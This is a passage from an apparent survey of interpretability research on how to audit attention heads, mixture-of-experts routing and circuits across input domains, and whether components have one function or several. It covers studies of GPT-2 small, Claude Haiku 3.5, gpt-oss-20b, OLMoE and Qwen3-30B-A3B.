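All three behaviours clearly matter to the model's output on these prompts, and making the head idle at other positions had little effect. But the researchers wrote the prompts to elicit these behaviours, so an auditor can't use the table to judge how much each one matters on ordinary text. There is also no overall coverage figure for this head, because so many rows are unclassified.

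Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, went from one head to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. For each layer they joined the outputs of its 12 heads into one long list and trained an SAE on it. Every SAE feature therefore has a direction that they can cut into 12 slices, one per head. They define head k's share of feature i as

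h(i,k) = ‖d(i,k)‖ / Σⱼ ‖d(i,j)‖,

where d(i,k) is the slice for head k and ‖·‖ is its length. If one head's slice has length 6, three others have length 2 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 6/12, or one half. For each head, they read the ten features in which it had the largest share. In 14 heads all ten were closely related. The other 130 had unrelated features among their top ten, and this is the basis for the estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs.

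The estimate could be too high or too low. All ten features of head 5.10 tracked what a passage was about and made related words more likely. The researchers counted this head as polysemantic because the topics were unrelated, but acknowledged that it could be one general "context" head. Eight more heads had only one or two features that didn't fit with the rest. However, a head's minor jobs may not appear among its top ten features, so the 14 heads are only candidates for having a single job.

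Kissane and colleagues checked one head, 10.2, without relying on SAEs. It seemed to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and also to predict the random characters at the end of web links. They built a dataset for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks. This is good evidence about that head, but their conclusions about the other 129 are based on reading SAE features.

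Another of the survey's results is awkward for research on single tasks. GPT-2 small has a much-studied circuit for choosing which of two people a sentence should name last. For example, "John and Mary went shopping, and John handed a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". For some heads in that circuit, none of the top ten features reflected the task, plausibly because the task isn't their main function.

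### The line-width head

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, is a tool built for studies of this kind. It shows an attention head's attention on examples from the full distribution, grouped by how strongly the head attends. Anthropic's own version also lets researchers type in test sentences. The score behind each attention weight measures how well a query, a short list of numbers derived from the current position, matches a key, derived from the earlier position. HeadVis can list the pairs of SAE-like features that contribute most to this match.

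Luger and colleagues used it on the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Besides attending from one newline to the previous one, this head links split years and split words. They took the token pairs with the strongest output and plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which these vary most, to check that the behaviours are separate inside the head and don't just look different to a reader. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Few of the examples they browsed fell outside these three behaviours, though they give no count.

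The feature breakdown correctly identifies years as a domain the head handles, but describes that domain too broadly. It pairs "the current token is 1" with the three digits that follow, which implies that the head should link every year from 1000 to 1999, but the head's strong attention stops after 1986. Only 13 of the thousand years are exceptions, but ordinary text probably mentions the 1990s far more often than the 1090s, so the description fails more often than that ratio suggests.

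Luger and colleagues picked this head for its cleanly separated behaviours, so it isn't evidence of how typical such heads are. They say they found it without much searching and expect to find more.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined how the same model predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The study mostly used specially wrapped prose, but it also looked at what the important heads do on a wider range of text. Some character-counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline attended instead to "@@", which marks off sections in git diffs (files that record changes to code). In a diff, it might make sense to start the character count somewhere other than the newline.

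They then put "@@" into an ordinary sentence whose next token should have been a newline. The heads attended partly to "@@", and the model became much less likely to predict the newline, which it had originally given a probability of 0.79. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most did only moderate harm and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that did serious harm were mostly code symbols and delimiters, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away.

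The researchers used what the heads do in code to disrupt the model's behaviour in prose. An auditor who had tested the heads only on prose would have had no reason to try those characters, and so could have missed this weakness as well as the heads' role in code.

### A head that passes a constructed test

Another head in the HeadVis study attends mostly between names of places, and sometimes names of people and teams. The researchers were puzzled that it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. They guessed that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong, and tested this with 185 sentences that placed five cities in one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20%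 expected by chance.

The head's weights support this. Luger and colleagues compared each country's query with each city's key by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The average was −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and 0.01 for a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the head's weights apply, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the weights turn a positive similarity into a negative one. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

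The head's behavior was much less clear on real text. Some of its examples have nothing to do with places, and others link places in a single region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues conclude they have isolated part of what the head does with places. The 98% accuracy is therefore for one kind of constructed sentence, and nobody has measured coverage on the full distribution.

One example that looked like noise did fit the rule. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had carried information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. Somebody who read only the text could not have found this, because the attention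 depended on information the model had stored at "a".

### Components that share one job

The heads discussed so far have more functions than their labels describe. Several components can also share a single function, in which case a label may describe the group accurately but not any one member.

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, and Kissane and colleagues investigated why it has both. They found that the top features of head 5.1 involved longer repeats, such as A B C ... A B, where the last two tokens match an earlier pair. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token rose from under 0.3 when one token matched to over 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5's average attention was already 0.7 with one match. In real examples of long repeats from the training text, they then replaced the second A with a random token, so that only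 B still matched. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. An auditor who tested only single-token repeats would therefore think head 5.1 nearly useless, and might think the two heads interchangeable after testing only long repeats.

Heads divide the task of counting characters more finely. To predict a newline, the model has to estimate how much room is left on the line. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found sets of heads in which each head responds to part of the range of characters remaining. In one set of three, the first head's output changes most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, the second's when 10–20 remain and the third's when 5–15 remain. The first head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of all three distinguishes every value. The description "detects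 the end of the line" fits all three heads but is too general to predict the output of any one of them.

The heads that count characters from the start of the line divide the work in a similar way. Each attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, which differs from head to head, and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

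A task can also be spread across many neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =". They found many neurons that each react to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond when one of the two numbers is even or falls in some range. Each neuron raises the right answer's score a little, and together they usually make it the highest. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

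Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by comparing the prompts that activated each one with the prompts that a proposed pattern should pick out. They counted a match when the overlap exceeded 0.6, which gave a label to 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Ablating all the neurons with one label lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the pattern applied. The average drop on other prompts was smaller. This supports the labels, but some labels failed on prompts where they should have applied.

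The 91% is the share of neurons that have a label, not a measure of input domains covered. Even between addition and subtraction, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. A more serious limitation is that every prompt in the study was an arithmetic problem. The study therefore leaves open what the same neurons do in other text, which is where Olah's own account of arithmetic failed.

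### Several functions, or one badly described

A component that is active on unexpected inputs may have several functions or, like Olah's floppy-ear neuron, a single function that researchers described too narrowly. A correct description of a single function should also apply in domains that nobody has tested, but a list of separate functions doesn't help auditors predict further ones.

The hardest case so far is a head that helps Claude Haiku 3.5 answer multiple-choice questions. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked the model when World War II ended and gave it three options. They found heads that attend from the answer position to the option the model internally marked as correct. They tested this by adding and removing the mark on different options and tracking how the model's answer changed. They warned that they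 name heads after their role in the prompt under study and generally do not expect it to be a head's only role.

Luger and colleagues then examined one of these "answer selection" heads across the full distribution and found no multiple-choice questions among its top examples. That isn't surprising, since such questions make up a small part of the training text. The head also picked out the relevant content when the model had to classify the sentiment of a text or continue a dialogue between two speakers.

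The head always seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it, which suggests a single function. Its queries, keys and outputs also form one continuous cloud, without the clusters of the line-width head. But the features differ from case to case. For example, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore contain many separate rules that happen to follow one template.

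The cloud is weak evidence, because behaviours can separate along directions that the plot leaves out. A test on the weights is more persuasive. The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and found that other features marking relevance, from broader contexts, ended up close to it. These features had been almost at right angles to one another before the weights brought them together. When they repeated the test with a year feature in the line-width head, they found only other features about years. The test can therefore give either result, and it depends less than browsing does on which examples someone reads. Luger and colleagues lean towards the view that the head has a single function, although they have tried the test on only a handful of features.

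Two further cases also look like single functions:

- **Induction by resemblance.** One head in the HeadVis study attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the newline that followed "dream". There is no earlier "gleam", so the usual description of induction fails. But the head does what an induction head does, except that it matches sounds where the standard version matches tokens. Olah made a similar point when other researchers refined the description of induction heads: he thought they had improved the account of one function and had not found unrelated ones. By his own account, his view that these heads mainly do induction comes from informal reading of random examples.
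- **Checking whether things fit.** Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow and whether 18+5=23. The same "concordance" heads attended more strongly when the statement was right, and the same "discordance" heads when it was wrong. An auditor who sorted inputs by topic would record one job for fruit and another for sums. The researchers' preliminary conclusion is that the heads check for matching properties in both.

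Machine translation provides a less settled example. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes a few "general-purpose" heads that handle different relations between words across languages and grammatical problems. It suggests that the outputs of these heads share some component, but leaves the details to later work.

Other heads are hard to sum up in one useful description. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) gives a separate label to each of the main directions that a head reads from or writes to. One head in layer 11, which earlier methods would have labelled a "Halloween head", also has directions that locate positions in the text. But these labels come from automatic methods developed for SAE features, so they are better evidence of what the directions respond to than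 of what the model uses them for.

Any component can be said to have a single function if the description is vague enough. "Moves relevant information" is true of nearly every attention head and predicts almost nothing. A fairer test is to write the description down first, then choose a new domain and predict which token the head will attend to. Nobody has done this for the answer selection head, because no description of it is precise enough.

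Luger and colleagues propose testing heads that seem to have several functions more directly, by building a separate head for each behaviour and checking that together these reproduce the original's output. They have not yet done this even for the line-width head.

A head may also be the wrong unit to audit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* breaks the weights of attention layers into small pieces without regard to the boundaries between heads, and finds that the pieces are interpretable and usually span several heads. If this holds widely, a head that seems to have three functions may only contribute to three functions, each shared by a group of heads. An auditor would then have to follow the pieces across the full input distribution, and coverage figures for single heads would mean less.

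### What a viewer can miss

Most of these studies start with strong activations, but weak ones can behave differently. Kissane and colleagues examined the whole range of activations for one SAE feature, which predicts the word "board" by induction. Its strong activations almost always came from real cases of the pattern, but some weak ones did not. Worse, a function could exist only in the weak activations of many components that each look simple when strongly active. Researchers have found a feature for Hebrew text hidden among neurons in this way. Luger and colleagues want to know whether attention heads also hide functions like this.

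Rare inputs are easy to miss for a different reason, and a broad sample can be worse than a narrow one for finding them. Multiple choice is the only job of the answer selection head that researchers had studied with causal experiments, yet someone who started from the head's top examples would not have listed it. Likewise, only constructed prompts revealed the 1986 cutoff. Browsing the full distribution is a good way to discover domains, but learning how a component behaves within them often requires constructed tests.

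The viewer's categories also cause errors. In the BERT study, some annotators found about half a pattern per direction on average, and one found 1.6. For 38% of the random sets of sentences, one annotator found a pattern and the other did not. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their types of arithmetic neuron are ones people can recognise, and that the model's own divisions may be different. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to newlines. They could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known line lengths, which showed that one feature might track the length of the current line and another the room left when the previous line ended.

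Automatic labelling is attractive because there is so much to read. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals. But automatic labels can miss the same things people miss. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the line-breaking analysis on openly available models and found that automatic labels often missed the features' role in counting.

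## Routing records from mixture-of-experts models

Anyone who can run a mixture-of-experts model can log which experts the router selects for each token. An expert that isn't selected contributes nothing for that token, so the logs show clearly when each expert was used, a record that heads and neurons don't provide. These logs are the most direct evidence available of how components divide inputs among themselves.

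### How routing works

In symbols, the router turns expert i's score hᵢ(x), for a token with hidden state x, into the probability

gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x)).

The layer then outputs

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over only the k experts with the highest probabilities.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and the router selects two per token. If the experts' scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer outputs 0.64 times A's output plus 0.24 times B's, and C and D do nothing. Some models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, rescale the selected probabilities to add up to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. gpt-oss-20b uses four experts per token in each of 24 layers, so its routing log has 96 entries per token.

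The simplest use of such a log is to check whether text from one source goes to particular experts. In October 2026, Lasy and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text sorted by source. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If GitHub code made up 10% of the text but 30% of an expert's tokens, the ratio would be 3. A few experts had high ratios for GitHub or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1. If each source had its own experts, most ratios would have been near 0 and a few very high.

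So these experts don't each serve one source, but they could still specialise in something found across several sources. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *SAE Interprets MoE* that such labels apply to whole documents while routing happens token by token, so every word of a maths problem told as a story is labelled mathematics.

### One domain or many

Lasy and colleagues therefore took their categories from the model itself, using SAE features as proxies for micro-domains. The features that send tokens to an expert should be related if the expert covers one coherent domain, but most should be unrelated if it covers a disjoint union of micro-domains.

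To find the features that matter to an expert's selection, Lasy and colleagues started from the expert's margin, which is its score minus the score it has to beat. In the example above, B scores 2 and has to beat C's 1, so its margin is 1. If a feature contributes 1.5 to that margin, removing it would lower the margin to −0.5, and the router would select C instead. The researchers estimated these contributions from gradients, which takes much less computation than removing every feature in turn. They favoured features that support an expert mainly on the tokens it receives.

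A language model described each expert's 20 best features, and the descriptions were sorted by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert handled a single coherent domain, all 20 features would fall in one cluster. If the features fell at random into 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, clusters on average. The experts averaged 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B.

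This is good evidence against the strict version of the single-domain hypothesis, but weaker evidence against a looser version. With only 50 clusters for all kinds of text, medicine might well occupy three or four of them, and the count ignores how similar the clusters are to each other. A useful comparison would be the number of clusters that 20 features from one recognised field occupy. The chance figure also assumes clusters of equal size. If the sizes are unequal, the chance figure would be lower, and the experts would look more like a random assortment.

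The descriptions of individual experts are more persuasive. One randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b handles words for bruises and other injuries, code and formal notation, the last pieces of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another handles C preprocessor directives and the names of spices. It is hard to think of a single domain that would cover either expert's inputs.

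These lists are probably incomplete. Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert, to highlight how the experts differ. But the router sends every token to several experts, so a feature may support more than one expert but appear on only one expert's list.

### Explanations that are too narrow or too broad

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues built on this finding, explains each expert with 45 features. For each feature, a language model reads passages in which the feature is active, including some where the router selects the expert and some where it does not. It then writes a single description of when the router selects the expert. A second model reads this description and 100 new passages with some tokens highlighted, and judges whether any highlighted token in each passage fits the description. The expert handled the highlighted tokens in 15 of the 100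 passages.

The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that the expert handled) with recall (the share of the expert's passages that the model flagged). RouterInterp averaged 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Looking up the 100 tokens that most often go to an expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively, and flagging every passage would score 0.26.

Lasy and colleagues also gave the explaining model other kinds of evidence about the experts of gpt-oss-20b:

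| Evidence | Precision | Recall | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of neighbouring tokens | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Whole passages | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Passages grouped by feature (RouterInterp) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The last row comes from a slightly different SAE than the 0.49 above. Explanations built from token pairs are too narrow because they name particular wordings and miss the other inputs the expert handles. Explanations built from whole passages are too vague, because an expert can handle unrelated kinds of passage that have little in common to describe. For an expert with average scores, the whole-passage description would flag about 40 of the 100 passages, 12 of them correctly. RouterInterp's description would flag about 20, nearly 10 of them correctly.

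Recall here is a kind of frequency coverage, since it is the share of the expert's active passages that the explanation gets right. The vague descriptions would easily rank highest on recall alone, but their low precision shows that they are too broad, as "animal" was for the neuron that detects pets.

Verbal descriptions also lose some of the information in the features. A simple classifier with direct access to all the active SAE features predicted the routing of single tokens in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b with an F1 of 0.73. The descriptions' score of 0.49 came from a different test, which used passages, so the gap is only a rough guide to the loss. In layer 20, the same kind of classifier scored 0.79 with up to 128 active features per token but only 0.28 with one, which suggests that a routing decision rarely depends on a single concept. Using 45 features instead of 25 made the average description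 about 90 tokens longer and raised its score by only 0.03.

The judging model seems reliable enough. On 150 passages, two people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the model 86%. The negative passages are more of a concern, because Lasy and colleagues drew them from passages in which the router never selects the expert. An expert in these models handles about one token in eight. If its tokens were scattered at random, it would be absent from only 7% of 20-token passages, so the negatives may be unusual text. The test also doesn't measure how well a description picks out the right tokens within a passage.

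### How the test set changes the score

In April 2026, Herbst, Wermter and Lee reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, and most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. They describe experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, which are narrower than a subject such as biology but involve more than handling particular tokens. For example, one expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

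Their labels come from a very small part of each expert's work. They ran about 2 million tokens through the model, split into some 62,500 passages of 32 tokens, and kept the 40 passages with the expert's largest contributions to the residual stream, gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖. The explaining model read 20 of these. The test used 10 others as positive examples and 10 passages on which other experts were highly active as negative examples. A high score therefore means that a label fits the top 0.06% of passages.

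When Lasy and colleagues applied this way of writing explanations to their own test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, 19% of the experts had descriptions so narrow that they scored zero. The two tests take their positive passages from different sources, and the later one also has a stricter judge. But the share of positive passages alone makes a large difference to the score. A description that flags 80% of an expert's passages and 20% of all others scores 0.80 when half the passages are positive, and 0.55 when 15% are. A description that flags every passage scores 0.67 on the balanced test and 0.26 on the other.

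The balance can even change which method looks best. Using the averages in the table, whole-passage descriptions would score about 0.76 on a balanced test, RouterInterp 0.72, and token pairs 0.67, which is no better than flagging everything. These scores are rough because averages over experts don't combine exactly. Still, a balanced test favours broad explanations, which an auditor should distrust most.

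The 15% test is closer to what an auditor needs because it roughly matches how often the router selects an expert. The other approach, ranking passages by the size of an expert's contribution, also has some merit as a crude form of effect weighting. If a small number of passages accounted for most of what an expert contributes, labels that fit only those passages could still have good effect-weighted coverage. Herbst and colleagues did not measure whether contributions are concentrated in this way.

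Even an expert's top passages can show it doing several jobs. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the label described completing common abbreviations. The other passages included the "An" of "Answers", the "j" of "jungle" and the beginnings of file paths. The label had perfect precision but a recall of 0.3. Another label described verbs of achievement, but its expert also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", and the label's recall was 0.1.

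Herbst and colleagues checked whether the labelled jobs are real. For 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote prompts from the labels, such as "We need to address the elephant in the room", where "the" should activate the expert and the expert should promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that promoted the target word most. This is weak evidence, because OLMoE selects only eight experts per token and the rest contribute nothing. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select the expert 80% of the time. This difference between the two sets of prompts is better evidence that the labels describe something the experts do, but prompts written from a label can't reveal jobs that the label leaves out.

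They also sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words an expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and they conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks more than in broad domains. Part of that increase is automatic, since splitting a cluster can raise this measure but never lower it. They don't claim that each expert performs only one task, and they recommend treating the labels as tentative.

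### Experts that serve every domain

In January 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues had reported almost the reverse in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and averaged the router's probabilities within each. In each layer, they looked for a "standing committee" of experts that rank among the top k in at least eight of the nine domains and whose rank is high on average and varies little. The committees had one to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. The shares were lower in OLMoE, between 14.5% and 44%.

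By default, the study recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Exam prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, so routing at that token may tell an auditor little about which experts handle physics or law. The study's figures suggest that this matters. OLMoE scored 0.90 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that all experts receive equal weight and values near 1 mean that one receives nearly all of it. A single token that used eight of 64 experts equally would score 0.875. The weight averaged over the whole exam was therefore about as concentrated as it would be for one token, as one would expect if the router treated the last token of nearly every question alike.

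Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees. They take this as a sign that the committees don't depend on the exam format. But in the 14 layers they report, only eight of the 28 web-text committee members also belong to the same layer's exam committee. Chance would give about one, so there is some stable core, but an auditor who identified a committee on one dataset couldn't assume that it has the same members on another.

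The committee experts appear to matter. The researchers blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. For the three layers they highlight, the share of correct exam answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model left more than a third of the questions unanswered. They acknowledge that they did not block randomly chosen experts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from blocking the committee in particular.

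An expert can handle inputs from every domain and still perform a single function. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, committee members repeatedly handled question marks and words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose", all of which occur in every subject. An expert for question words would be easy to explain, and testing it on law would give a fair idea of what it does in chemistry. The committee result is therefore evidence against experts that each specialize in one subject, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an expert's inputs have anything in common.

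### Inside the experts

Two studies from November 2026 look at smaller units. In one, Zhuo and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the output of an MoE layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and selects eight. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, so they could calculate exactly how much each expert adds to a feature. In the four-expert example with rescaled weights, suppose A (weight 0.73) adds 1 unit to a feature before weighting and B (weight 0.27) adds 9. After weighting, A contributes 0.73 and B contributes 2.43, so B supplies 77% of the feature's activation with 27% of the routing weight. In layer 30, the largest contributor to an active feature supplied 51% of its activation on average, while the highest routing weight averaged 23%.

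They counted an expert as dominating a feature if its average share was at least 20%. In each of the three layers they studied, more than half of the million or so features had exactly one dominant expert. For each expert in layer 30, they sampled up to 2,000 of the features it dominated, had a language model describe them, and condensed the descriptions into a short label. About 87% of one expert's sampled features concerned Java, compared with 2% of features from the other experts. Another expert's features were similarly concentrated on front-end web development. A language model grouped the 128 labels into 11 domains, the largest being computing (28 experts), text form (21), and mathematics and reasoning (20). In 19 of the 20 pairs of experts whose features overlapped most, both experts were in the same domain.

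The procedure hides some of the disorder in this division, which looks like the orderly one that RouterInterp failed to find. At least a dozen labels join unrelated themes, such as "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". The labelling model was limited to nine words and told to drop minor themes if they didn't all fit. The grouping model then had to place each expert by its main theme, so Star Wars ended up under computing. The map of 11 domains fairly describes what experts mostly do, counted in features. An auditor worried about minor themes should read the labels, and preferably the feature descriptions behind them.

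In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron in an expert by multiplying the size of its activation, the expert's routing weight and the length of the vector the neuron writes. They used text from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and took the top 6.25% of the neurons in a layer for each kind of text. In six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their top neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

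Some of the overlap in top neurons between similar texts could arise because those texts go to the same experts. To check, the researchers kept the number of top neurons in each expert fixed and chose the neurons at random. The real overlap was 22–40 percentage points higher than the overlap from random choice, so similar texts use the same neurons within an expert as well as the same experts. Most experts contained top neurons for several kinds of text, but not in equal proportions. For an average kind of text, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons important for that kind alone, and the router favoured those experts on such text.

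The format of a task mattered as well as its subject. Two samples in the same format shared 61–67% of their top neurons on average, while multiple-choice and free-answer texts on the same subject shared only 35%. A list of domains based only on subject would miss this difference. It is another reason to doubt that experts that handle all of MMLU, where every question is multiple choice, would handle the same subjects in conversation.

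### Conflicting results or different units

Zhou and colleagues propose that an expert can hold important neurons for several domains and still receive extra tokens from the ones it holds most neurons for, which is why one researcher finds a preference and another finds no clear boundary. Their data fit this account, which also explains why the Pile ratios are mostly close to 1 with occasional spikes, and why a label can accurately describe an expert's main theme but omit the other domains it handles.

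The committee study and the SAE study examined the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so their results can be compared expert by expert. Wang, Xu and colleagues number the layers from 1. Zhuo and colleagues may number them from 0, which would make their layer 30 the other study's layer 31. The committee in layer 30 is experts 40, 65 and 116. Zhuo and colleagues label 40 as competitive programming, 65 as a mixture of biblical references, fiction franchises and SVG path coordinates (used in vector graphics), and 116 as e-commerce listings. The committee in layer 31 is experts 24, 57 and 92, which they label as text formatting, front-end web development and medical anatomy. Under either numbering, experts that took about 41% of the routing weight at the end of exam questions are mostly labelled as narrow specialists.

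Both results can be correct. The labels are based on counting each feature once, however often it is active. The front-end expert could dominate hundreds of rare features about web pages and a few very common ones that are active whenever a question ends. Its label would then describe most of its features but only a small part of its activity. To check this and measure the expert's coverage, someone would have to weight the features by how often they are active and how much they affect the output.

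The choice of unit explains only part of the disagreement. RouterInterp's experiments used OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, while Zhuo and colleagues used only Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has two to four times as many experts per layer as those models. Qwen3's developers also balanced the experts over large mixed batches, which tends to increase specialisation by domain. Herbst and colleagues applied one method to three models and got their highest scores on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its experts may be more coherent than those of the other two models, and running RouterInterp on it would be a good way to test this.

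### Where an expert was used and what it did there

A routing record shows conclusively when an expert is not used. If the router never selects an expert on medical text, that expert contributes nothing there, and an auditor does not need to explain it for such text. The record is much less informative when an expert is selected. Herbst and colleagues point out that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and that its output could be close to zero.

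The tokens an expert receives also don't show what it does with them. In layer 30 of the model Zhuo and colleagues studied, the tokens most often sent to expert 72 are "the", "and" and "of". One of the features this expert dominates is active on the symbol "<=", but only where the symbol controls the loop of a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. A log of routed tokens would include the symbol but not its role in the search. When one expert receives both preprocessor directives and spices, the log cannot show whether the expert does something similar to both or processes them separately.

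RouterInterp has the same limit. Its average recall of 0.64 on gpt-oss-20b measures how well a description predicts when the router selects an expert. Even a perfect score would not show what the expert adds to the residual stream or whether later layers use it. Lasy and colleagues make a related point about a study in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned a model's safety refusals on or off. The result shows that those experts take part in refusing, but not that they do nothing else.

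## Experiments that carry an explanation from one domain to another

A routing log shows which inputs an expert processed, but not whether an explanation that fits the expert on one kind of text also holds on another. Researchers can check this directly with a transfer test, in which they develop an explanation on one input domain and score it, unchanged, on a second.

Most transfer tests use circuits. A circuit is a limited explanation, because it lists which parts of the model matter without describing what they do. But it predicts that the model will behave much as before when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and a computer can check this prediction on thousands of inputs.

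### How researchers find and score a circuit

To look for a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that reads its output. GPT-2 small has on the order of ten thousand edges, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million. Each prompt is paired with a counterfactual prompt that lacks the clue to the right answer, such as "27 + 13 =" for "10 + 50 =". The researchers estimate how much the model's answer would change if one edge carried its value from the counterfactual prompt while the rest of the model ran on the original prompt. They average these estimates over the dataset and keep the edges with the highest averages.

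Then they ablate all the other edges and measure faithfulness, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

m is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the counterfactual one. G is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. If m is 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and −1 for the ablated model, then f = 5/6, or about 0.83. Researchers commonly accept a circuit if f is at least 0.8. f can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the full model, and it can fall below 0.

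The formula exaggerates errors when the denominator is small. A circuit that overshoots the full model's gap by 0.3 scores 1.06 if the denominator is 5, but 4 if the denominator is 0.1. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sentence for which a circuit of 31 edges came within 0.27 of a perfect score, while a larger circuit missed by about 80. They attribute such extremes mostly to the division rather than to bad circuits, so a very bad score on a single prompt is weak evidence that a circuit has failed there.

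For a transfer test from domain i to domain j, Rai and colleagues compute the shortfall

Δ = f(circuit from j, tested on j) − f(circuit from i, tested on j).

Both terms use the same test prompts because some domains are harder than others to capture with any small circuit. Suppose a circuit found on prose scores 0.9 on prose and 0.6 on code. If the circuit found on code also scores 0.6 on code, the prose circuit has transferred perfectly, even though its score fell by a third.

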